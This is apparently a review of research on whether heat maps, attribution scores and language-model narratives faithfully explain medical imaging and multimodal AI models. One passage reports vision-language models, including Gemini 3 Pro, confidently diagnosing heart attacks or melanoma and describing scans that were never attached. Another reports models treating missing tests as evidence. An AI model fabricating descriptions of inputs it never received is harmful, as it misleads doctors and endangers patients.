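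In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found an explanation for the false alarms. They trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. The first group's training images had a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second's on half of each, and the third's on none. The first group used the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Yet five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, highlighted the watermark for all three groups. Whether an image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in attribution to that area, and whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%.

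These were photographs of pets, but side markers and hospital tags on X-rays are also bright shapes with sharp edges. If a saliency map highlights a marker, the network is responding to it, but it might respond the same way to any sharp edge. The highlight is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to treat the marker as a sign of disease. In the COVID-19 case, the stronger evidence was that swapping the markers changed the prediction.

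An interpretable model may reveal a planted shortcut more directly. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a network that produces a picture of what it has learned to associate with each disease. After the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays showing an enlarged heart, the text was legible in the picture for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the picture for fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies an enlarged heart.

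### Maps as a warning of wrong predictions

A doctor with one X-ray and one map mostly needs to know whether this prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the map helps, on 25,554 X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their networks flagged were false alarms, so a warning sign would have been valuable. For each map they calculated how strongly the attribution was concentrated on the chest:

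concentration = share of the attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

They then used AUC to measure how well concentration separated correct flags from false ones. For the convolutional network, concentration scored 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for a flag, did better at all three sites, scoring 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the map to a warning system that already used confidence raised its AUC by at most 0.011.

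In Hanoi, adding the map made the warnings for the convolutional network worse. At the training hospital, flags whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be false alarms than other flags with the same confidence, and the warning system had learned this. In Hanoi, they were less likely to be false alarms. If doctors there had kept only the half of the flags with the highest confidence, the share of false alarms would have fallen from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have reduced it only to 50%.

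Concentration on the chest is a crude measure because a map can highlight the wrong part of a lung. A radiologist who compares the map with a specific finding might do better. But Chapagai and colleagues give a mathematical reason not to treat Grad-CAM as a second opinion. Many convolutional networks end by averaging each activation map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. In such a network, the cells of the Grad-CAM map, before the software sets negative values to zero, add up to the network's score apart from a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is spread over the image, but gives no independent evidence that the score is right.

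## Controlled tests on models that combine several kinds of data

A saliency map assigns credit for a model's output to different parts of one image. If the model also uses notes, blood tests or other scans, the map can't show how much the image mattered compared with them, which a doctor needs to know.

### Two convincing explanations and one ignored X-ray

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. Standard software explains each input separately, drawing a heat map over the hazy parts of the lungs and highlighting words such as "cough" in the note. The model may have learned only that "cough" often appears in the notes of patients with pneumonia, and may hardly use the X-ray. But because both explanations look sensible, a doctor may conclude that the X-ray confirmed what the note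 suggested.

Rescaling the colours separately for the image and the text makes this worse. Suppose covering the most important patch of lung lowers the predicted risk by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting "cough" lowers it by 40 points. After rescaling, the patch and the word will look equally important.

Agarwal's example is an illustration, not an experiment. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, measured the same problem in trained networks. They covered the image one patch at a time and the text one word at a time, recorded how far the outputs moved, and added up the changes:

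share of a modality = total change from covering its parts / total change from covering the parts of all modalities

Their networks identified chest diseases and medical devices from 3,677 pairs of an X-ray and its written report.

| Network | Share from X-ray | Share from text | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with a small text network | 2% | 98% | 0.904 |
| Vision transformer with a language model | 13% | 87% | 0.966 |
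| Convolutional network with a language model | 18% | 82% | 0.927 |
| Convolutional network with a small text network | 59% | 41% | 0.892 |

The reports describe what the X-rays show, so they often revealed the answer even after the researchers had deleted the disease names. Text-only networks reached an AUC of 0.941, and image-only networks reached 0.677. A model could therefore score well on this test by relying on the text, but that would be of little use for an X-ray that nobody had read yet. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) calls this modality collapse, in which a model given only one modality, usually text, does about as well as the combined model. This shows that the combined model makes little real use of the other modality.

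These shares are approximate. Gapp and colleagues warn that very small patches make the image look less important than it is, because covering one of them barely changes the output. Covering one piece at a time also misses information that appears in both modalities, because the network can still get it from the uncovered one.

### Dividing accuracy among modalities

Shapley values can also measure a modality's contribution. Each modality is a player, and the payout can be the model's performance on a set of test patients instead of its prediction for one patient. Suppose the AUC is 0.50 with no data, 0.70 with the X-ray, 0.80 with the note and 0.84 with both. The X-ray adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.12. The note's Shapley value is 0.22, and the two values add up to the total rise from 0.50 to 0.84.

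*Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications* divided AUC among four modalities in this way. Images contributed most to diagnosing chest disease, while measurements recorded over time contributed most to predicting length of stay and death within 48 hours.

The meaning of such a value depends on how researchers obtain the accuracy for each combination. They can train a separate model for each one, which measures how much information the data contain, or blank out modalities in a single trained network, which measures what that network uses.

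A combined model can ignore data that is useful on its own. Gapp and colleagues also predicted relapse in patients with head and neck cancer. On a measure similar to AUC, a network that used only the tumour's outline on CT scans scored 0.678, while one that used only clinical records scored 0.572. When the researchers combined the two kinds of network, the combined network's reliance on the scans was 0%, and it scored 0.605. A comparison of separately trained models would therefore give the scans substantial credit, even though the combined network ignored them. The test set had only 89 patients, so the exact scores are uncertain.

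### Brain tumours on four MRI sequences

Jin and colleagues tested whether heat maps identify both the right modality and the right place within it. Their network sorted gliomas into lower and higher grades using four MRI sequences: T1, T1C (T1 after an injection of contrast agent), T2 and FLAIR. Each sequence makes different tissue stand out, and doctors don't give them equal attention. One neurosurgeon in the study spent about 90% of the reading time on T1C.

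To find out which sequences the network relied on, the researchers set different combinations of sequences to zero, measured the network's accuracy each time, and calculated a Shapley value for each sequence. They then ranked the four sequences twice, once by Shapley value and once by the total positive score each received in the heat maps. The agreement score is 1 if the two rankings order all six pairs of sequences the same way, 0.67 if they agree on five pairs, and 0 if they agree on three.

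They could not score Grad-CAM this way because it produces only one map for all four sequences. The network's first layer adds the sequences together at each point:

first-layer value = w₁ × T1 + w₂ × T1C + w₃ × T2 + w₄ × FLAIR

If all the weights are 1, a total of 6 could be 6 from T1C alone, or 1 from T1C and 5 from FLAIR. Later layers receive only these totals. Grad-CAM works from one of the last layers, so it can't separate the sequences. Two other methods, Kernel SHAP and feature permutation, also gave a single map in this study. For the remaining 13 methods, average agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.87, so most ranked the sequences roughly correctly, though results varied widely between patients.

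The researchers then designed a stricter score, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), that also checks the location:

MSFI = Σ φₘ × (share of sequence m's heat map inside the tumour) / Σ φₘ

Here φₘ is the importance of sequence m. Suppose T1C has an importance of 0.3, FLAIR has 0.1, and the others have none. If 60% of the T1C map and 20% of the FLAIR map lie inside the tumour, MSFI is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.5.

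On real scans this score, like other localisation scores, mostly measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, Jin and colleagues generated artificial tumours, round for low grade and irregular for high grade, and trained a second network on them. The tumour's shape always matched the correct grade on T1C, but only 70% of the time on FLAIR. When they made the two sequences disagree, the network followed T1C 99% of the time, so a faithful map should highlight the tumour on T1C.

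| Method | Agreement on ranking of sequences | MSFI, artificial tumours | MSFI, real tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | One map for all | 0.02 | 0.04 |

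None of the 16 methods reached 0.5 on the artificial tumours, so even the best placed more than half of its T1C map outside the tumour. This result is poor, but somewhat better than it looks, because a map that coloured everything equally would score only the tumour's share of the image, which may be small. Part of a faithful map may also fall just outside the tumour, since a network that distinguishes round from irregular shapes must find the tumour's edge. The researchers blurred the maps before scoring them, which spreads more of the colour outside the tumour.

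The ranking of methods is also open to doubt. Guided Backprop came first, but it had behaved much like an edge detector in the weight tests on everyday photographs, and edge detectors are well suited to tumours with clear outlines. In a deletion test on the real scans, LIME did best of the 16 methods, although it scored only 0.05 on the artificial tumours. The two tests used different networks, and the deletion test may favour LIME because LIME also computes its scores by removing regions.

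MSFI also doesn't measure how a method distributes colour across sequences, because it divides each sequence's map by that map's own total. A method could put nearly all its colour on FLAIR and still score 1, provided the little it put on T1C lay inside the tumour. Grad-CAM's score of 0.02 therefore means that only 2% of the map fell inside the tumour, and is not a penalty for giving every sequence the same map.

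Jin and colleagues also checked whether an implausible map could warn doctors of a wrong prediction. For 12 of the 16 methods, MSFI scores on real scans showed a statistically significant difference between correct and wrong predictions, but the two groups overlapped so much that a doctor could not use a poor map as a warning. Six neurosurgeons who rated maps for plausibility hardly agreed (0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The researchers noticed that doctors tended to assume a map was completely faithful, and to accept or reject the model's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked.

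The study dates from 2022 and covers one diagnosis. Its main model was a convolutional network with 88% accuracy, and the neurosurgeons were five residents and one fellow. Grad-CAM might be able to produce a map for each sequence in newer networks that process the sequences separately for longer.

### Credit for tests the patient never had

All four MRI sequences were available for every patient in that study. In ordinary care, some tests are often missing because they are expensive, invasive or unavailable, yet most models need a number in every field. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, finds that when software fills in the missing values, the result is often phantom attribution, in which the explanation credits a modality that nobody measured in the patient.

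For example, suppose a model adds 40 percentage points to the predicted risk of dementia if a PET scan shows an amyloid level above 50, and adds nothing otherwise. Amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. In the population, 40% of people have a level of 80 and 60% have a level of 10, so the average level is 38 and the scan adds 16 points on average. If a patient has not had the scan, the software enters the average level of 38, which is below 50, so the model adds nothing. That is 16 points less than the population average, so the SHAP chart shows a bar of −16 for PET, as if the patient had had a reassuring scan.

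Kamalov measures the size of the problem as a share of all the credit in the chart, ignoring plus and minus signs:

phantom share = Σ |scores of missing modalities| / Σ |scores of all modalities|

If the patient's other scores are +24 for cognitive tests, +16 for MRI and −8 for age, the phantom share is 16 / (24 + 16 + 8 + 16), or 25%.

The study used 307 volunteers with mild cognitive impairment, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. All of them had cognitive tests, demographic data and four costly tests: an MRI scan, an amyloid PET scan, a spinal fluid test and a genetic test. Kamalov hid every possible combination of the four costly tests, then restored them to see how the prediction changed. The table compares five ways of handling a missing test, averaged over the 15 combinations.

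| What the software does with a missing test | AUC with tests missing | Phantom share, reference with every test at its average | Phantom share, population reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the average value | 0.881 | 0% | 17.8% |
| Enters 20 plausible values in turn and averages the results | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Enters the average and flags the test as missing | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
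| Uses a placeholder learned in training | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Leaves the test out of the calculation | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |

With the population reference, between 12% and 23% of the credit went to tests the patient had not had. This share rose with each missing test, reaching 28% to 45% when all four were missing. When only one test was missing, the share was largest for PET and smallest for the genetic test, which matches how much each test changed the prediction when Kamalov restored it.

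The 0% in the table is an artefact of the reference. If the reference sets every test to its average and the software also fills gaps with averages, a missing test has the same value in the reference and the patient's record, so its score must be zero. In the small example, setting amyloid to 38 in the reference would likewise remove the bar of −16 without changing the patient, the model or the prediction. A developer could therefore report no phantom attribution just by choosing a reference that matches the filled-in values.

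Even leaving the test out did not remove the problem, although Kamalov expected it to. The chart still compares the prediction without the test to predictions for people who had it. Kamalov adds that a missing test can itself be informative, as it probably was for the blood tests that nobody ordered in the pneumonia data. That explanation fits hospital records better than this experiment, because the models here learned from people who had every test.

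Like the breakfast score, phantom credit can be a correct description of the program, but the bar needs a label such as "PET: not done, average value used" so that the doctor can see where the −16 came from. Labeling it only "PET" implies that somebody looked at a scan.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Some systems give the attribution scores to a language model, which turns them into a short text for the doctor. Kamalov tested what happens to phantom credit at this stage. Four language models wrote 51,200 narratives about 40 of the volunteers, covering every combination of missing tests and all five ways of handling the missing data. Three were small open models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

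The prompts gave the language model different information about missing tests. Kamalov checked whether the narratives mentioned that tests were missing, and whether their statements about how a missing test would affect the assessment were correct. A statement that getthe test would or would not change the assessment counted as correct if it matched what happened when the hidden result was restored. The assessment counted as changed if the predicted risk moved by at least 10 percentage points.

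| Prompt | Open models: missing tests acknowledged | Open models: advice on tests correct | Sonnet 5.5: missing tests acknowledged | Sonnet 5.5: advice on tests correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention missing tests | 48% | 39% | 90% | 17% |
| Names the missing tests | 88% | 27% | 88% | 6% |
| Template with fields for missing tests | 85% | 41% | 95% | 82% |
| Template, followed by verification | 84% | 69% | 95% | 99.9% |

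Naming the missing tests in the prompt largely stopped the open models from citing them as evidence. When the prompt didn't name them, 17.5% of a sample of the models' narratives cited missing tests as evidence, compared with at most 0.6% under the other three prompts. One narrative treated a missing MRI, PET scan, spinal fluid test and genetic test as reassuring negative findings.

The advice on tests was much worse, because the attribution scores do not show how the model would respond to a result it has not received. The open models mostly overstated the value of tests. In 71% of their statements, they wrote that a missing test would change the assessment, but it did so in 26% of cases. In 76% of its statements, Sonnet 5.5 wrote that the test would not change the assessment, and in some of those cases it did. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) found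 the same tendency to understate the effect of missing data in ten image-and-text models tested on general tasks.

The accuracy figures should be compared with those of a program that always prints "this test would not change the assessment". Across all the prompts, restoring a test left the prediction roughly unchanged in 74% of the cases on which the open models gave advice, and in 83% of Sonnet's. Such a program would be useless because it would never recommend a test, yet it would have been about as accurate as Sonnet with the template, and more accurate than the open models even after verification.

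A separate program checked each statement. For advice on tests, it restored the hidden result, ran the prediction model again and compared the two predictions. If a statement was wrong, the language model received the reason and revised its text, up to three times. This is a good way to repair the narratives in an experiment, but the program cannot check advice on tests this way on the ward, where the result of a missing test does not exist yet.

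Kamalov suggests running the model on hypothetical values instead. For the patient in the small example, a low amyloid level would leave the estimated risk unchanged and a high one would raise it by 40 points. If the patient resembles the rest of the population, the scan has a 40% chance of changing the estimate, and the advice should give that probability rather than a yes or no. Even correct advice concerns only the model's prediction, and a test that changes the prediction may not change the treatment.

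Verification also failed to correct statements about whether a finding raised or lowered the risk. Among the open models, 86% to 88% of these statements agreed with the attribution scores, whichever prompt the models received. The checking program missed nearly all the errors because it recognised only 120 statements about direction or ranking in a sample where a language-model judge found 8,615 about direction alone. With the template, agreement rose with model size, from 74% for the smallest open model to 92% for the largest, and Sonnet contradicted the scores in only two of 4,228 statements.

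Prompts about missing tests also led the small models to sometimes report a test as missing when the patient had had it. This happened in 3% of narratives about patients with complete data. A template with a field the models could fill with "none" eliminated the error.

Kamalov reports that the odds of a narrative citing a missing test as evidence doubled with each unit of phantom share, where one unit is the whole range from no phantom credit to nothing but phantom credit. Going from 12% to 23%, the range between the best and worst of the five methods, would therefore raise the odds by only about 8%. Each additional missing test multiplied the odds by 2.4. For the text, naming the missing tests in the prompt therefore matters much more than choosing a better way to fill gaps, though that choice still matters for the chart.

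The evidence has other limits. Language models did most of the judging, and one physician confirmed a sample of 50 annotations drafted by a language model. The volunteers had all agreed to a PET scan and a spinal tap, so they differ from ordinary patients at a memory clinic. In 60 other participants whose tests were actually missing, the narratives mentioned or left out the gaps at rates similar to those for hidden tests, which suggests that hiding tests imitates real gaps fairly well.

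### Removing a modality and running the model again

A developer can test a model without attribution by blanking out one modality, running the model again and recording how much the prediction changes. Agarwal proposes using this test to check explanations: if blanking the X-ray barely changes the prediction, an explanation that attributes much of the prediction to the X-ray is wrong.

*Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests built on the same idea. Its example is a model that estimates ejection fraction, the percentage of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, from an echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart) and an ECG. A value of 40% or lower indicates a form of heart failure. ECGs are available almost everywhere, but many clinics lack the equipment and expertise for echocardiograms, so the model may often have to work from the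 ECG alone.

The tests distinguish loud failures from silent ones. Suppose a patient's true ejection fraction is 35%, and the model correctly diagnoses heart failure when it has both inputs. If it estimates 42% without the echocardiogram, it misses the diagnosis, but the failure is loud because the estimate is close enough to the 40% cutoff that a doctor might check again. An estimate of 58% would be a silent failure, because it looks like a clearly healthy heart. A hospital can measure how far an estimate is from the cutoff without knowing the true value, so it can set a rule for which estimates need a second look.

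To check that the software worked, Bui and colleagues ran it on artificial data in which they had made the echocardiogram more informative. Removing the echocardiogram raised the average error by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the ECG. Removing either input also caused some missed or false diagnoses, and a similar proportion of these were silent (31% and 32%). An input can therefore matter more to accuracy without its loss being harder to notice.

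The results on 245 real test cases are more limited.

| Inputs | Average error in ejection fraction | AUC for a value of 40% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Echocardiogram and ECG | 10.28 points | 0.766 |
| ECG only | 18.57 points | 0.693 |
| Echocardiogram only | 15.13 points | 0.750 |

The researchers replaced the missing input with zeros, although the network had trained only on complete data. The zeros may have disturbed the network as well as removing information, as black squares can in deletion tests. The echocardiogram-only row fits this explanation, since the error rose by almost half while the network's ability to rank patients hardly changed. The table shows how this network would behave if a hospital sent it zeros, but not how much information the ECG contains.

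Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run the analysis of loud and silent failures on the real patients' data. The figures come from one run on data from one American hospital. The software also reveals little about how modalities interact when there are only two, because removing one is the same as using the other alone. On artificial data with laboratory tests as a third modality, it showed that the ECG and laboratory tests together still predicted worse than the echocardiogram alone.

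Removing a whole modality can reveal that a model did not use the X-ray, which separate heat maps for each modality can't. This test does not show which part of the X-ray mattered, so developers need another method for that.

### Models that select their own evidence

In *SMILE*, Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026) built the explanation into the model. For each patient, one part of the network scores the pieces of each modality, such as patches of a scan or individual blood tests, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. Another part makes the diagnosis from those pieces alone. In principle, this makes the explanation faithful about what the model used.

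The network used CT scans and 81 clinical measurements from 751 patients with COVID-19 to predict severe illness. It kept 30 of the 100 patches in each scan montage and 20 of the measurements. Its accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier model, so selecting the evidence did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers chose the patches and measurements at random, accuracy was 80.3%. Calling every patient mild would have been right 73% of the time, so the choice of evidence accounts for a good part of the network's advantage over that baseline.

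Yang and colleagues compared their network's built-in explanations with LIME and SHAP, applied to a similar network without built-in selection. They kept only the parts of the image that each explanation marked as important and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On the COVID-19 scans, it fell by 30.2% for the built-in explanations, 36.4% for LIME and 48.1% for SHAP. The built-in explanations did best, but a network that used only the selected patches should have lost no confidence. The training method replaces a strict choice to keep or discard each patch with a gradual one, so discarded patches may still have influenced the diagnosis.

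The selected pieces also don't show how the model combined them. Yang and colleagues say their method leaves the interaction between modalities implicit, and they plan to model it directly. Because the network selects a fixed number of pieces from every modality, it will mark 30 patches of the scan even for a patient whose diagnosis depends entirely on the blood tests. A doctor who saw those patches could assume that the scan had supported the diagnosis, the same mistake as with Agarwal's pneumonia model.

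## Heat maps from medical vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. A doctor can upload a chest X-ray, ask whether the heart is enlarged, and get "yes", sometimes with a heat map of the model's attention. If the heart is red on the map, the doctor will probably assume the model based its answer on the heart.

### From attention weights to a heat map

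The model divides the X-ray into squares, for example 16 rows of 16, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. The words of the question also become tokens. All of them pass through a stack of layers, 34 in MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. In each layer, a token collects information from other tokens, and attention weights set how much it takes from each:

weightₚ = exp(sₚ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

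information collected = Σₚ weightₚ × valueₚ

Here sₚ measures how well token p matches the token collecting information, and valueₚ is the information token p supplies. The weights add up to 1. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

The model produces its "yes" or "no" from the last token of the question. Software draws the heat map from that token's attention weights on the 256 image tokens. It averages the weights over the heads and some of the layers, arranges them in a 16 by 16 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray.

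The attention map shows the weights but not the values they multiply. Suppose three squares have matching scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values would change the score for "yes" by 0, 2 and −1, their contributions are 0, 0.49 and −0.09, so the brightest square on the map contributes nothing. Image tokens also exchange information, so a bright square may carry evidence from elsewhere in the X-ray.

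*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the value vectors by calculating how much each image token adds directly to the score of the next word. Its deletion test, on everyday photographs, measured the model's support for its own text on a scale where the full image gives 100 and a blank one gives 0. Deleting the 5% of pixels with the most attention lowered support to 84, while deleting the top 5% ranked by the paper's own method lowered it to 71.

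### The July 2026 audit

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether heat maps from medical vision-language models show what drives the answer. They used the original MedGemma-4B and two versions fine-tuned to answer consistently when a doctor rephrases a question. Fine-tuning changed layers 15 to 19 in one version and all 34 layers in the other. Their paper *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the approach and reports that it reduced contradictory answers from 14.6% to 4.4%.

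The audit also covered the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B and the chest X-ray model CheXagent. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps served as positive controls, so their maps should score well if the test works.

The first test compared attention maps with boxes drawn by radiologists on 637 Spanish X-rays. For the original MedGemma, coverage was 3.7% for the true box, 4.2% for a box shifted to the wrong place, 5.2% for a distant random box and 4.8% for a box of random size. The fine-tuned versions showed the same pattern, and so did maps from other layers.

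The second test used radiologists' outlines of 643 findings. No map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total inside the outline. Fine-tuning all of MedGemma's layers raised the share of attention maps with their brightest point inside the outline from 7.2% to 42.9%. That share was 0.2% for LLaVA-RAD and 0% for Qwen3-VL.

The 22% limit counts less against MedGemma's maps because one of the controls, the DenseNet classifier, did no better. Its maps placed 20.9% of their total inside the outline, and their brightest point fell inside it 37.5% of the time, compared with 21.4% and 42.9% for the fully fine-tuned MedGemma. Both classifiers' maps fitted the true outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did, so the test can detect localisation, but it does not distinguish the best MedGemma maps from the controls.

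The third test used occlusion to measure faithfulness. The researchers covered each of the 256 squares in turn with grey and measured the effect on the model's preference for its answer. They then compared the ranking of squares by effect with the ranking by attention. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The last two columns show how much of the attention and the effect lay inside the radiologist's box.

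| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Attention inside box | Effect inside box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.10 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | −0.05 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.17 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.12 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.14 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The attention maps understated how much MedGemma's answers depended on the marked region and overstated it for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL put the most attention inside the box, so its maps would look the most reassuring to a doctor, but covering the box's squares had little effect on its answers.

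When the researchers considered only the size of each effect, not its direction, integrated gradients and two attention-based methods also had negative correlations on all three versions of MedGemma, between −0.18 and −0.28.

### Why LLaVA-RAD's positive result means little

LLaVA-RAD is the only model in the table whose attention agreed with the occlusion test, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Covering a square of the image could therefore hardly change its output, so the correlation is between attention and very small fluctuations. A developer who checked only the correlation would choose the model that used the image least.

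Part of the 99.1% arises because most of the questions had the answer "yes". *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports that "yes" was correct for 81% of these Spanish X-rays, so a perfect reader who said "yes" whenever the image was missing would give the same answer with and without it 81% of the time. On 78 American X-rays with about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, such a reader would keep the same answer for about 50%, but LLaVA-RAD did so for 79%. Removing the image did shift the model's probabilities, but seldom far enough to change its answer.

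### How far the audit can be trusted

The negative correlations are weak. Even −0.17 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings, so MedGemma's attention gives almost no information about which squares matter, and it doesn't reliably highlight the wrong ones either. On 300 questions about Vietnamese X-rays, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06.

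The occlusion test may itself push the correlations towards zero, because covering one small square of an enlarged heart barely changes the answer. The measured effect may then be mostly noise, and even a faithful map would correlate poorly with noise. A small nodule has the opposite problem, since it may fill only part of a square. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried fills other than grey, and none produced a positive correlation for MedGemma.

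Sadanandan and Behzadan write that the classifiers passed all three tests, but they do not report the correlation between the classifiers' maps and the effects of covering squares of the image. That comparison would strengthen the evidence that attention is unfaithful, because it would serve as a positive control and show how high the correlation can be.

CheXagent does not expose its attention, so the researchers covered the radiologist's whole box and compared the effect with covering a random region of the same size. This avoids the problem of evidence spread over many squares. On the Vietnamese X-rays, covering the box did much more damage than covering the random region, but on the Spanish ones there was no clear difference. A vision-language model can therefore rely on the right region, at least on some data. The researchers claim only that a doctor can't tell from the heat map whether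 it did.

### Answering without the image

LLaVA-RAD is an extreme case of a common problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading commercial models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models retained 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Guessing can account for much of such a figure, since a model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions would retain 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. But the researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the leading multimodal models and the radiologists on new questions.

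The models' answers seldom mentioned that the image was missing. When Asadi and colleagues prompted Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans and skin photographs that they had not attached, it often produced diagnoses of serious disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore lead to an alarming diagnosis, with a detailed description of an image the model never received. These descriptions looked no different from those of real images, so a written explanation is no better than a heat map as proof that the model used the scan.

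In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that seven smaller models used the image more on three sets of yes-or-no questions.

| Input | Accuracy | Average confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76% | 87% | 100% |
| No image | 54% | 79% | 60% |
| Black image | 54% | 79% | 57% |
| Another patient's image | 56% | 90% | 62% |

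Accuracy fell almost to chance, so the models had used the images. Two unrelated sets of answers would agree about half the time, so the 60% agreement is less alarming than it looks. The models' confidence is more worrying, because it was higher with the wrong patient's image than with the right one.

Wu and colleagues built a warning system that measures how much the support for an answer falls when the image is missing, black, noisy or blurred, and uses the result to predict whether the answer is wrong. Its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.56 to 0.58 for methods that check whether repeated answers agree. The system needs questions with known answers for training, and Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on the same benchmarks, so it may do worse in a new hospital.

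Questions that are hard to answer without the image also help test whether a model uses it. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) presents a set of questions about CT and MRI scans. Models that weren't given the images answered 2% to 10% of its open-ended questions correctly, compared with 11.5% to 33% on two older sets.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models do not consistently make more use of the image. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) replaced X-rays with a blank image. MedGemma-4B still gave the same answer 66% of the time, and MedGemma-27B, which is almost seven times as large, did so 85% of the time.

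In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, some much larger. They kept the question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. They also blacked out either the region a radiologist had marked or a region of equal size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table shows the percentage of the models' correct answers that changed.

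| Model | X-ray with opposite answer | X-ray with same answer | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 | Too few answers | Too few answers |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that read the X-rays perfectly would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second. The first three models used the image, but kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray made the opposite answer correct. The largest model, Mistral, changed its answers about as often whether or not the correct answer had changed. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

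High accuracy did not reveal these differences. On questions where the finding was always present, a language model that received no X-ray scored 91.8%, more than any model that used the image. Gemma's average of sensitivity and specificity was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's on questions that required the X-ray.

Two radiologists read some of the same altered images. When a black rectangle hid the marked region, one changed 38% of previously correct answers and the other changed 13%. On these cases, the first three models in the table changed 20% to 28%. Much of the evidence for a finding may lie outside the marked region, so a model that keeps its answer when that region is hidden has not necessarily ignored the disease.

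Lotfinia and colleagues tested the models' answers, not their heat maps. Their results make it less likely that newer models ignore X-rays, but they do not show that attention maps have become more faithful. Outside researchers can't run the audit's attention tests on leading commercial models because the companies don't release the internal weights.

### Maps tested where the evidence is known

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 attribution methods on six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. To separate errors in the heat maps from the models' own errors, they used a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the editor altered the rest of the X-ray.

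The score is the area shared by the highlighted region and the radiologist's box, divided by the total area the two cover. Averaged over three datasets, attention scored 14%, integrated gradients 13% and occlusion 20%. Choosing the best cut-off for each method raised all three to 25–26%. One gradient-based method averaged 23% while highlighting almost the entire X-ray, so the tuned methods were barely better than highlighting nearly everything.

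These results support the audit's conclusion and do not depend on its 256 squares. However, the questions are unusual. Only 2.3% passed the filter for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, perhaps partly because the image editor did not always remove the finding convincingly.

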